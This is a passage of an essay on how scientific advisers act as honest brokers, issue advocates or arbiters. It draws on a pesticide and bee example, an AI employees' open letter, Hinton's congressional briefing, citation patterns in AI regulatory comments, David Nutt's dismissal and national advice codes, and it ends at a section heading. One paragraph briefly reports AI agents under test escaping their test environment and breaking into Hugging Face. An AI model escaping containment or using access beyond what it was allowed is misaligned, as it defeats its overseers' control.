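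Silence also has consequences. Farmers are allowed to use the pesticides until the minister forbids them, so if the adviser says nothing, they will keep spraying. She may feel that she has stayed out of politics, but the effect on the bees is the same as if she had recommended another season of use. This is a stronger argument against silence than for advocacy, because an honest broker doesn't stay silent either. A broker can list "let spraying continue" as an option next to the ban and estimate how many colonies would die under each. The minister then has to make a deliberate choice to keep the existing policy.

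Advocates also argue that declaring a view is more honest than hiding it. An entomologist who wants a ban may pick her examples to suit it whether or not she says she wants one. If she does say so, the minister can ask what she left out or consult someone who opposes the ban, and nobody could accuse her of stealth advocacy. But if she gives a probability of 70 per cent, the minister still can't tell whether an entomologist with no view on the ban would have said 50. Her declaration is more useful if she states the probability separately from the recommendation and says what result would make her withdraw each.

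### Lindblom's thoughtful partisan

Charles Lindblom, the Yale political scientist who coined the term "thoughtful partisan", doubted that an analyst could speak for the public interest. According to Dotson, Lindblom thought that no expert has the time, information or value-free perspective to determine the correct policy, so all analysis serves some group. A thoughtful partisan accepts this and still treats the data honestly.

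Pielke's issue advocate also works for particular interests, but tries to narrow the choice. Lindblom's partisan tries to help people with opposed interests solve a shared problem. In the bee case, an issue advocate for the beekeepers would press for a full ban. A thoughtful partisan on the same side would find out what farmers would lose under a ban, then look for a spraying schedule or a different chemical that reduces the loss. She might promote a measure she considers second best because farmers would accept it. An honest broker could list the same measures, but would give the list to the minister without taking the beekeepers' side. Lindblom expected much of the work to happen away from the minister, as groups change their positions in response to one another. He called this "mutual adjustment" and thought it could produce coordinated action without an official deciding on it.

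Dotson gives the example of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Fees alone might tempt them to hide what they use, or to switch to a substance that is just as dangerous but less well known. The institute's scientists therefore work with firms and regulators to find safer substitutes that the firms can afford, and help introduce them. They can do this without first proving how much harm a chemical does, which EPA scientists must do before the agency can impose a costly prohibition.

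Dotson admits that this approach tends to produce small steps, but adds that decades of scientists' calls for radical climate action have rarely produced large ones. The approach suits problems where a partial solution is worth having. An expert who thinks that a catastrophe is a year away, or that only a complete halt would prevent it, can concede little in a negotiation.

### What the advocate's opponents fear

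An advocate often gets access to ministers because of her scientific reputation, and they may defer to her on matters where she has no special knowledge. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, complained in September that "AI guys act as if they're a priesthood speaking Latin". He wanted to ban AI that improves itself and thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not gone far enough, so he was not asking the experts to be more cautious. But listeners who cannot follow the technical part of an argument also cannot separate it from the speaker's preferences.

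In *Scientists and Democracy*, a review of Pielke's book, Lackey (2008) discusses the book's comparison between science advice and the intelligence used in the Iraq war. Everyone agrees that the intelligence assessments politicians used should have been free of policy preferences, and scientists are appalled when such assessments are not. Yet many scientists readily argue for their own policy preferences on stem cells or climate change. An open advocate could answer that the problem with the intelligence was that the preferences were concealed, and that an analyst who openly argued for war would have been easier to resist. This reply is fair for a scientist who writes to a newspaper, but less convincing for an official adviser, whom the minister consults partly because she is not campaigning.

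Advocates may also select their evidence. In court, the opposing lawyer presents whatever the first lawyer leaves out, but a minister may hear only one side. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a study of the research used by US congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two parties. Only 5 per cent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. The two sides may have worked on different subjects, so this doesn't prove that anyone chose papers dishonestly. Still, a legislator who relied on one side's reading list would see little of the research the other side used.

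The remaining objection is that advocacy can harm colleagues. Lackey thinks many people, fairly or not, already see scientists as "just another political advocacy group". If so, an entomologist who campaigns against pesticides makes people less likely to believe other scientists, including those who have never campaigned for anything. This is a claim about public opinion, so researchers can test it.

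### Experiments on trust

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment on American adults in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. It included 1,235 people, according to IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn’t be too scared of the public when discussing climate change*. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The researchers wrote statements with six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

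One of the researchers describes the results in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation. Participants found Wilson about equally credible when he described new evidence, when he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, and when he called for action without naming a policy. He lost no noticeable credibility by arguing for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants. His credibility suffered only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. Most kinds of advocacy did not reduce trust in scientists generally.

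Wilson's post about several policies resembles what an honest broker would write, and it made him no more credible than most of the advocacy did. This counts against the idea that experts must avoid recommendations if they want to keep the public's confidence. But the finding of "no noticeable decline" doesn't rule out a small one. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 206 people. A comparison of two such groups would usually detect a fall in credibility of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), but would miss a fall half that size about two-thirds of the time.

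The nuclear result is difficult to interpret. The researchers take it to mean that scientists should be careful about recommending specific, unpopular policies. That fits the data, but participants may also have been surprised to hear this recommendation from a climate scientist. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything, so he would not have regained their trust by keeping quiet.

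The experiment also tested a mild form of advocacy. Participants saw a single post by an older white man, without the interview it promoted. He never mentioned a party, and they rated all his statements as more scientific than political. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings in a commentary, but warned colleagues not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions, according to the publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

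For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen group of Americans that *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general less, which is the harm to colleagues that Lackey feared. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates. Individual academics seem to lose trust in a similar way, since Americans tend to find them less credible the more strongly they express political views online, whether on the left or the right.

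The two experiments are compatible, because people who accept a scientist's argument about coal may still resent a journal that tells them how to vote. An endorsement also covers all of a candidate's policies, and a scientific journal has no expertise on most of them.

A much larger survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, found that most people trust scientists and that more people support than oppose their involvement in policymaking. But respondents were judging scientists in general, and may have had in mind a scientist who agrees with them. This kind of survey cannot show how people react when a scientist recommends something they dislike.

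All this research is about members of the public, not officials who receive advice in private. A minister can question an adviser over several meetings and check whether her earlier advice was right. The congressional staff who told Bruce Smith they would turn first to a lobbyist were happy to rely on a declared advocate. But an adviser may have to serve the next government too, and a new minister who has read her campaign posts may react as the Trump supporters did. Researchers could test how officials react by giving them identical briefings and varying only what they learn about the author's campaigning.

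High trust is not always a good sign, either. A stealth advocate may enjoy a great deal of it until somebody finds out.

### The July letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement to the US government. They warned that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

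The signers presented themselves as company employees who wanted something from government, so they were open issue advocates. It is less clear whom they spoke for. According to the website, the comments some signers added are personal and do not necessarily represent their companies' views, but it lists senior signers under their job titles, and one signer runs his company. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably.

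The letter does not fit neatly into Pielke's scheme. His advocate narrows the choice, but these signers wanted to add an option, since nobody can currently slow all the leading companies together. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that they asked for mechanisms to be ready, not for a change of pace now. But they recommended only one policy, whereas a broker would also have set out the alternatives, such as doing nothing or Khanna's proposal to make developers liable for illegal acts by their AI. Jasanoff has argued that narrowing the options can help people who disagree, and this letter may be an example, because its modest request let people with different views sign it. In that respect the signers behaved like thoughtful partisans, although they were mostly accommodating one another, not people who oppose any limit on AI.

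The modest wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret. thezvi takes them as proof that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are "terrified". But he also praises the letter because people could sign it without thinking there was enough evidence to intervene, and someone who signed on those terms may not be terrified. The signers were also self-selected, and the letter doesn't include the number of colleagues who declined, so an official cannot use it to estimate what AI researchers think.

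Some news organisations reported a stronger demand than the statement made. CNN's headline described the employees as "calling for a slowdown", and AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) described a petition for help in slowing the release of the most advanced models. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote that the statement "is not a call to pause AI development". Shivam is right about the text, but the confusion is understandable because Leo Gao of OpenAI said in one of the published comments that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Advocates who choose their wording this carefully also need to correct people who misreport it.

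The duty to warn applies well here, because these people can see things inside their companies that officials cannot. For the same reason, officials cannot check what they say. The letter reports that the companies "believe" they could be close to automating research, but it gives no measurements. The signers also have interests at stake, since an agreed pace could protect the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said that any slowdown must not feel like "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, or like collusion between the companies. The signers' job titles are on the list, so an official at least has reason to ask about their interests.

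### Hinton's September briefing

On 16 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI and who won a Nobel prize in 2024, privately briefed members of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders had arranged the meeting to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The other announced speakers were Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

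Sanders already had a policy when he hosted the briefing. NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026) reported that he had introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and that days before the briefing he had called for a treaty to pause advanced development. An expert who accepts such an invitation should know that the host will probably use whatever she says to support the bill. Pielke has this responsibility in mind when he asks experts to understand the politics before they engage.

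Hinton thought that Congress had "maybe a year", or slightly longer, to introduce safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He told reporters that AI was now designing better AI, that this would get out of control unless people did something, and that "We need to slow down." That last statement is clearly a recommendation rather than a finding, so he was acting as an open issue advocate, although the press reports do not show him naming a role for himself.

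Hinton's expertise doesn't support all these statements equally. He is well placed to explain how AI systems contribute to AI research, but his summary was very compressed. Shivam describes the same development as one in which AI systems do parts of the research "while humans remain firmly in control". Hinton's deadline depends both on a forecast of the technology and on how quickly Congress can legislate, and a senator probably knows more about Congress than he does. To support the forecast, he pointed out that predictions used to put superintelligence 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many researchers now say only a few years. This shows how opinion has moved, but not why the latest forecasts would be better than the earlier ones.

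He also called a recent security breach a "little Chernobyl". In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The comparison conveys that a technology got away from the people running it, but it also brings to mind a disaster that killed people, and the reports of this breach describe no deaths. An advocate may reasonably use such a vivid comparison with reporters, but in a briefing it would be better to say how the two events are alike.

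Only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, attended the meeting, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, citing NBC News. Other Republicans may have stayed away because open advocacy attracts mainly people who already agree with it, or because of Sanders rather than Hinton. One meeting isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The meeting was a briefing, not a formal hearing, so nobody kept a transcript or took sworn testimony. The public knows what Hinton recommended, but other experts cannot check what he told the members to support it. Without a record, it is also impossible to say what role Cotra played. Stan describes her as a Hugging Face investigator, and someone who explains what happened in a breach could be a science arbiter, but it is unclear whether she did only that.

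### Reading roles from citations

Hinton and the letter's signers made their recommendations openly. Most advice to American regulators comes less conspicuously, in written comments. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must usually invite public comments and consider them before deciding. Tran and colleagues tried to use the evidence in such comments to identify who was acting as an honest broker and who as an issue advocate.

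The study covered 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies. A docket is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. Excluding mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the citations. In a test on hand-marked comments, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format.

The table shows how often each group cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of equal length.

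| Commenter | All sources | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | no reliable difference |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | about 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | about 3.4 times |
| Universities | 2.40 times | about 8 times |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, so a university comment of the same length had nearly ten.

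Of 779 commenters, 55.8 per cent cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 produced more than half of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. No type of commenter was reliably more likely than another to cite itself. When citing research articles, universities cited their own work most, in 40.3 per cent of cases compared with 15.6 per cent for businesses. However, 64.1 per cent of the businesses' self-citations were to preprints (papers made public before peer review), compared with 38.5 per cent of the universities'.

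Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of citations to research articles. The share ranged from 26.4 per cent for trade associations and coalitions to 51 per cent for civil society organisations, but the differences between types of organisation disappeared once the researchers allowed for comment length and for variation between individual organisations. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, of which 43.5 per cent later passed peer review. Some of the others were probably too recent to have done so.

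Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society organisations act as honest brokers, because these organisations often cite every type of source and so leave "a range of options open". They classify businesses as issue advocates, because businesses cite less and rely mostly on websites. They call this "clear evidence" of the businesses' role, but it isn't, because they admit that they did not record which policies any comment endorsed.

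Suppose a campaign group sends the minister forty references, including toxicology papers, court rulings and government statistics, that all support a full ban on the pesticides. A manufacturer's engineer sends two references and describes four ways to reduce the bees' exposure, including one that would cost her employer money. The engineer would be the broker by Pielke's definition, even though the campaign group cites more sources.

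The figures have other explanations too. An engineer who writes from experience may have nothing published to cite. Companies also put technical reports on their own websites, and the researchers do not know what the cited websites contained. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited far more legal and government sources than businesses did, so some businesses may leave the references to their association. Civil society organisations were also the largest group among the 38 heaviest self-citers. Tran and colleagues accept that self-citation narrows the evidence, whoever does it. They also suggest that roles may depend more on the organisation than on its sector, which their data support better than the contrast between civil society and business.

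Their results count against one worry about industry influence, because companies did not overwhelm regulators with technical references in these comments. But companies can also influence policy through lobbying and congressional testimony, which the researchers did not study. And citations do not necessarily change a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

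To identify brokers, researchers would have to read the comments for content. They could record every policy a comment describes, which of them the writer prefers, and whether the writer cites any evidence against that preference. An official reading a single comment could make the same check in a few minutes.

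## What government codes ask of scientific advisers

Anyone can send comments to an American regulator and choose how far to go in recommending a policy. Official advisers usually work under a code that restricts this choice. Britain wrote its main principles after a home secretary dismissed his chief adviser on drugs in 2009, in a dispute largely about the adviser's role.

### The dismissal of David Nutt

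Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts illegal drugs into three classes, which determine the maximum penalties. In 2009 possession carried a maximum of seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C. The act also created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises ministers on the measures it thinks they should take. The council's legal role therefore went beyond answering factual questions.

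The government moved cannabis from class B to class C in 2004. Three years later, amid worry about a stronger form known as skunk, it asked the council to look again. The council reported in 2008 that cannabis probably contributed to psychotic illness, but only weakly, and a majority of members thought it should stay in class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations but rejected that one. She told parliament that when a problem was serious and the harm uncertain, "we must err on the side of caution". Cannabis returned to class B in January 2009.

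Smith was in effect deciding how much evidence she needed before acting. She considered missing a danger to young people worse than raising a false alarm, so she was willing to act on weak evidence. Supporters of deferral want ministers to make this kind of judgement, and she made it openly.

David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, was by then chair of the council. He criticised the decision in a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, and the organisers published an edited version, *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009), that October. Nutt said that cannabis smokers were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, while tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. The council had estimated that preventing one episode of schizophrenia would mean stopping about 5,000 young men from ever using cannabis. Nutt also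 thought that the scientists who wanted to move ecstasy from class A to class B had "won the intellectual argument".

Comparing 2.6 with 20 cannot show which drug does more harm, because it leaves out how common and how severe each illness is. The estimate of 5,000 young men is more useful to a minister. Nutt made two arguments against Smith's caution. He doubted that putting a drug in a higher class deters anyone and thought it might even make the drug more attractive, but he admitted that nobody had the evidence to settle this factual question. He also complained that precaution "starts to distort the value of evidence". But a minister can accept every figure in the lecture and still prefer to be cautious, and pharmacological evidence cannot show that preference to be wrong.

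Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, dismissed Nutt the day after the lecture appeared in print. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," he wrote in a letter quoted in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009). He told the Commons that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. Earlier that year, Smith had made Nutt apologise for comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding.

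Johnson wanted an adviser close to a science arbiter, who answers the question and then keeps quiet about what the minister does with the answer. According to Corbyn (2009), in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap, and described his remit as helping government and parliament "to do the right thing" about drugs and health. Johnson answered that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

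They also disagreed about the capacity in which Nutt had spoken. Richard Garside, whose centre had organised the lecture, insisted that Nutt gave it as a professor and never mentioned that he was the council's chair (Garside, in *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). This is true, but Nutt said "we" when he described the council's reports and the drugs it was reviewing, so a listener could easily have thought he was speaking for the council. Johnson had some reason to complain of confusion. It is harder to see why this called for dismissal and not a clarification, especially as Nutt had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand.

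Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defended Nutt's dismissal and denied that it threatened free speech or the recruitment of advisers. John Krebs wrote that by Johnson's standard he should have been dismissed as head of the Food Standards Agency a dozen times. He thought that science should assess risks and policy should manage them (Krebs (2009), in *Reefer madness*). But he recalled that his expert group "drove policy" on foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, so he did not keep the two separate in that emergency.

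Pielke discussed the case in *Chief scientists are not superheroes* (Research Professional News, 2013). He argued that an adviser who disagrees with a decision has the same choices as any government employee: accept it quietly, work for change from within, speak out and suffer the consequences, or resign. This view fits a salaried departmental scientist better than it fits Nutt, whose post was unpaid and whose council existed to be independent. A government that seeks advice from outsiders for their independence cannot expect them to behave like its staff.

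Five members of the council resigned, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Warning*. Johnson met the council on 10 November and promised to write to all its members with his reasons if he rejected its advice again (Jones, 2009, *Scientific Advice and Government*).

### The Principles of 2010

Within a week of the dismissal, a group of senior scientists sent the prime minister a list of principles that would have protected proper academic activity from sanction or dismissal and guaranteed advisers the freedom to repeat rejected advice in public. The government dropped both guarantees from its own draft, according to Times Higher Education's *Principled stand*. The draft instead included a clause that government and advisers should "work together to reach a shared position" (BES's *Principles on Scientific Advice to Government Published*). That clause would have been hard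 to reconcile with independence, because an adviser who must agree with the minister cannot report findings the minister dislikes.

The final text left it out but kept a rule that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", although more than 40 eminent scientists had objected that this was subjective. The science minister, Lord Drayson, assured MPs that nobody would lose a post unless the government could clearly identify a breach of trust (Corbyn, 2010, *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*), but the text does not include this assurance.

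Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), advisers must respect the government's democratic mandate and accept that science is only part of what it has to consider. They may publish their research, speak to the media and, subject to confidentiality, make their advice public even when it contradicts policy. They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

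Ministers should not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication. A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before deciding. After the decision, the government should explain its reasons publicly and represent the evidence accurately.

Johnson's defence of the cannabis decision shows what the last duty might involve. An MP asked him whether it would have been irresponsible to follow the council's advice if more young people had then started using the drug. He said yes, and that this was why Smith had rejected the advice. Another MP, Lynne Jones, pointed out that the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used cannabis in the previous year fell from 25.3 per cent in 2003/04 to 18 per cent in 2007/08, while the drug was in class C. The fall may have had other causes, but a minister who gives a possible rise in use as a reason should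 mention that use had been falling.

Nutt thought the new Principles would have allowed the comments that led to his dismissal, and he asked the government to confirm this (Science Media Centre's *David Nutt comments on 'Principles on scientific advice to Government'*). He was probably right that they would have let him publicise rejected advice, but a minister could still have said that he had undermined mutual trust.

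The Principles apply only to independent advisers. Departmental chief scientific advisers and other civil servants follow different codes of conduct, so a government scientist who briefs ministers on AI has none of these freedoms to speak.

### What a committee must do with the evidence

The UK government's Code of Practice for scientific committees is far longer than the Principles and contains most of the rules about evidence. It is guidance, but a committee that cannot follow part of it, perhaps for security reasons, should have its secretariat record why.

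A committee should work free of influence from ministers and officials and should help to set its own agenda. Ministers may attend as observers, but the published minutes should record what they contribute. The secretariat's officials usually come from the department that the committee advises. They draft the papers, so they must take care not to bias them.

Members must consider whether the public would reasonably think that an interest might influence them. They declare businesses, contracts, research funding (including money they have only applied for), past expert testimony and the interests of close relatives. The committee publishes these declarations, and a member with a conflict should withdraw from the discussion. Members need not declare unpaid media work in which they offer their expertise personally, but must declare anything that "goes beyond this". An entomologist who writes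 unpaid articles in favour of a pesticide ban might honestly be unsure whether she has to declare them, but they are what a minister would most need to know about to judge whether she is an advocate.

The chair must make sure that the committee considers the full range of scientific opinion, including unorthodox views. Specialist members must describe the range of opinion in their field as well as their own views. The committee must also check that the research it uses is reliable, and if it relies on outside information it has not reviewed, it should say so in its report. For example, a committee that used the 1978 tumour counts from the dioxin study without examining the slides would have to disclose that.

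The committee should put its advice in writing, in language the public can understand, and explain its reasoning, assumptions and the extent of the uncertainty. It should also state any risk management principles it has applied, which is close to what Douglas asks of advisers who lean towards caution. If it offers options, it should separate those that reflect different readings of the evidence from those that involve social, ethical or economic considerations. Jasanoff's broker would supply the first kind of option and Pielke's the second, so a committee could do both jobs under this rule, provided it labels which options are which.

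Members should aim for consensus without hiding their differences. If they cannot agree, the report gives the majority and minority positions with the reasons for each, without naming anyone unless the members ask. Everyone should then support the committee's position and avoid undermining its authority. If a member puts the probability that pesticides are killing the bees at 40 per cent and her colleagues put it at 70, the report can include her reasons. It is unclear whether she may then publish an article attacking her colleagues' estimate, because she should support the committee's position but the Principles leave her free to present her research.

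A committee should publish at least its work programme, agendas, minutes and annual report. It should also publish its final advice if the chair and members think this appropriate, and record the reasons if they don't. Advice should normally come out when the department receives it, but not during an election campaign.

The committee should also have a way to revisit old advice when new findings appear, and its reports should indicate, where appropriate, what new information would prompt a review. Stating this in advance could save a minister from waiting years to learn whether an expert would change their mind.

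The code's rules on speaking out are stricter than the Principles suggest. Members who talk to the media in a personal capacity must say so at the start, and must not comment on the committee's work or its published advice. Nutt discussed his council's reports on cannabis in a lecture and wrote an accompanying newspaper article. If this rule had applied to him, his claim to be speaking as a professor would have counted against him. He would have done better to speak as chair, because the code allows a chair to explain the committee's advice publicly when a disagreement with ministers remains unresolved.

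### The food committees' checklist

Six committees that advise Britain's Food Standards Agency also follow a more detailed list of 29 principles. The committees' chairs drew it up in 2006, and the agency last updated it in July 2026. The left-hand column below paraphrases eight of the checks in the agency's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, and the right-hand column applies them to the bees.

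| Check | What it could mean for the bees |
|---|---|
| State the scope of the literature search | Say whether it covered bee diseases as well as pesticides |
| Ask outside experts about unpublished data | Ask the manufacturer for trials it never published |
| Assess each study's design, measurements and analysis | Find out how a field trial kept its unexposed hives away from sprayed fields |
| Mark which references have had peer review, and by whom | Separate journal articles from the beekeepers' own survey |
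| Challenge the assumptions of earlier reviews | Ask why the last review counted only deaths in summer |
| Consider whether another interpretation fits the same evidence | Ask whether a virus would have killed the bees at the same time |
| Treat risks and benefits with equal rigour, as far as possible | Estimate the harvests saved as carefully as the colonies lost |
| State whether the evidence is changing or static | Tell the minister that a large trial will report next year |

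Members of these committees can attach a minority report with their names on it. The committees must state how robust their conclusions are and how much judgement went into them, but should use "the minimum caveats consistent with accuracy". That instruction conflicts with Betz's advice to hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. The food committees' approach is probably better, because ministers are more likely to read a short list of caveats.

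These committees are designed to be science arbiters. They assess risks and leave the agency to manage them. When the agency's board discusses a policy, the chair may confirm that the paper reflects the committee's advice and answer questions on the science. But the committees may also comment on the risks of different policies, and raise wider concerns if they say which ones lie outside their expertise.

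Neither list has a rule for how probable a claim must be before a committee asserts it. A committee could follow all 29 principles and call a chemical harmful when the probability of harm was 30 per cent, or wait until it reached 95 per cent.

### Codes outside Britain

The IPCC comes closer to filling that gap, because its authors share a scale of words for probability. Its principles require reports to be neutral about policy, though authors may deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. They can estimate what a carbon tax would do to emissions, but not recommend one. This is mainly a science arbiter's role. The working group that assesses ways of cutting emissions also does some of an honest broker's work, and Pielke's criticism of the panel rather underrates this. In 2010 the panel had to admit that its 2007 report had no sound basis for claiming that the Himalayan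 glaciers could vanish by 2035. It then added a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to have a fair balance of the points of view represented. Britain's code forbids members to represent outside interests, whereas some American members sit openly as representatives of an industry or a consumer group. A balanced committee could act as an honest broker even if every member were an issue advocate. But nobody has said how to measure balance. In 1989 three federal appeal judges heard a complaint that a committee on food safety had no consumer representative. One found the committee balanced enough, another did not, and the third thought the law gave courts no usable standard.

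President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14303 in May 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), governs the science that federal agencies produce and use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) lists criteria for this science, including that it be reproducible, falsifiable, clear about errors and uncertainties, open to unbiased peer review and free from conflicts of interest. The order also required agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies of Trump's first term, according to AERA's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"*.

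Hardly anyone objects to the criteria themselves. CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* welcomed the order, which also directs agency heads to allow for dissenting viewpoints and to protect employees from attempts to suppress them. On paper, this gives staff scientists more protection than the British Principles, which do not cover them. FABBS's *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) disputed the order's premise that public confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, cited surveys in which confidence was lower than before the pandemic but had since begun to rise. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter objecting, more seriously, that the order lets political appointees decide when scientists have broken it.

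The criteria may also be too strict for some agency decisions. Nobody can repeat a bee die-off, so an agency that waited for reproducible results might never act. The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely or overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent, and someone has to decide what counts as "overly". In the dioxin case, a regulator who assumed that no dose is safe would have to defend that choice in a way that one who assumed a safe threshold would not. The order thus treats agency scientists as arbiters of fact but directs them to worry more about one kind of mistake than the other.

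Japan's code is the most demanding about what advisers should do after a decision. The Science Council of Japan revised its *Code of Conduct for Scientists* in 2013, two years after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Under the code, scientists who advise on policy should explain the uncertainties and the range of expert opinion, and accept that science is not the only basis for a decision. If the government departs from the scientific community's advice, they should, when necessary, ask it to explain why to the public. Johnson removed Nutt for doing something rather similar. The adviser acts as a science arbiter until the decision and then as something like a public auditor, which is not one of Pielke's four roles.

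### Facts only, but also a recommendation

Most of these codes rest on the division Krebs described between assessing a risk and managing it. Douglas denies that the division holds, because even the pathologist must choose which error to risk when a slide is doubtful. The British code reflects both positions. A committee's evaluation of risk "should be objective", yet when the evidence has gaps and a decision cannot wait, the committee should use its judgement to decide what it is best to recommend, if anything. To do that, it needs some view of how bad each mistake would be. The code requires the committee to record its rationale wherever possible but does not mention the consequences of error. A committee could therefore comply fully by writing that the evidence was "insufficient" without saying what it was insufficient for.

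The drugs council had the same difficulty. Its evidence concerned how harmful cannabis was compared with other drugs, but a drug's class also sets the maximum prison sentence for possessing it, so recommending class C meant recommending a maximum of two years. Johnson could treat the recommendation as advice and Nutt's defence of it as politics only because the act called for scientists to give both in one answer.

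Pielke would instead object that a minister who follows the British code will often get a good assessment of one chemical and no account of what else she could do. A committee may offer options when the science is uncertain, but public consultation on policy options is generally the department's job. The code does make stealth advocacy harder by having committees label the options that depend on values.

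### What happens when someone breaks a code

The British rules have no legal force of their own. An adviser who thinks a minister has broken them complains to the department's chief scientific adviser, who can take a serious case to the government's chief scientific adviser. A minister with a complaint about an adviser goes to the government's chief scientific adviser and the science minister. They check whether anyone has breached the Principles or the Code, but neither document sets a penalty.

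Neither of them lists the grounds on which a minister may dismiss an adviser for speaking out. The Campaign for Science & Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) had asked for such a rule, and wanted ministers to consult the chief scientific adviser before any dismissal. The Commons science committee wanted the Principles added to the Ministerial Code, which sets the standards of conduct for ministers (UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009)). Drayson failed to get them added before the 2010 election, but the version issued afterwards told ministers to have regard to them. The prime minister decides what happens to a minister who breaks the code, so an adviser who has annoyed the government ultimately relies on its head for protection.

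In practice, the codes are enforced mainly through publicity. Johnson promised written reasons only after resignations and days of bad headlines, and a minister whose committee works on a less newsworthy subject than cannabis would face few of either. Ministers also remain free to reject advice. In 2023 the drugs council advised against controlling nitrous oxide under the 1971 act, and the government made it a class C drug anyway.

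American advisers and campaigners can at least go to court. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from sitting on its advisory committees, but not scientists who worked for the companies it regulates. Researchers and environmental groups sued, and their lawsuits ended the rule. Under Executive Order 14303, by contrast, each agency's head appoints a senior official to judge alleged violations and correct the science, so a scientist's political superiors decide whether she has met the standard.

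The British code warns committee members that they can be liable in a civil court for negligent scientific advice, a risk that ministers do not share in the same way. Departments are supposed to arrange indemnity for members from the day of their appointment. A member who checked the evidence carefully would have a good defence even if the advice turned out to be wrong, but might not have one after letting a false reassurance stand, as the experts did at L'Aquila.

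## The roles that official AI advisers claim and play

Governments have set up several sources of AI advice since 2023, and most of these advisers promise, as the IPCC does, not to recommend policies. An adviser who kept strictly to that promise would be a science arbiter. The AI advisers do more, partly because someone has to decide which risks to cover, how to measure them and how to describe them.

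### The International AI Safety Report

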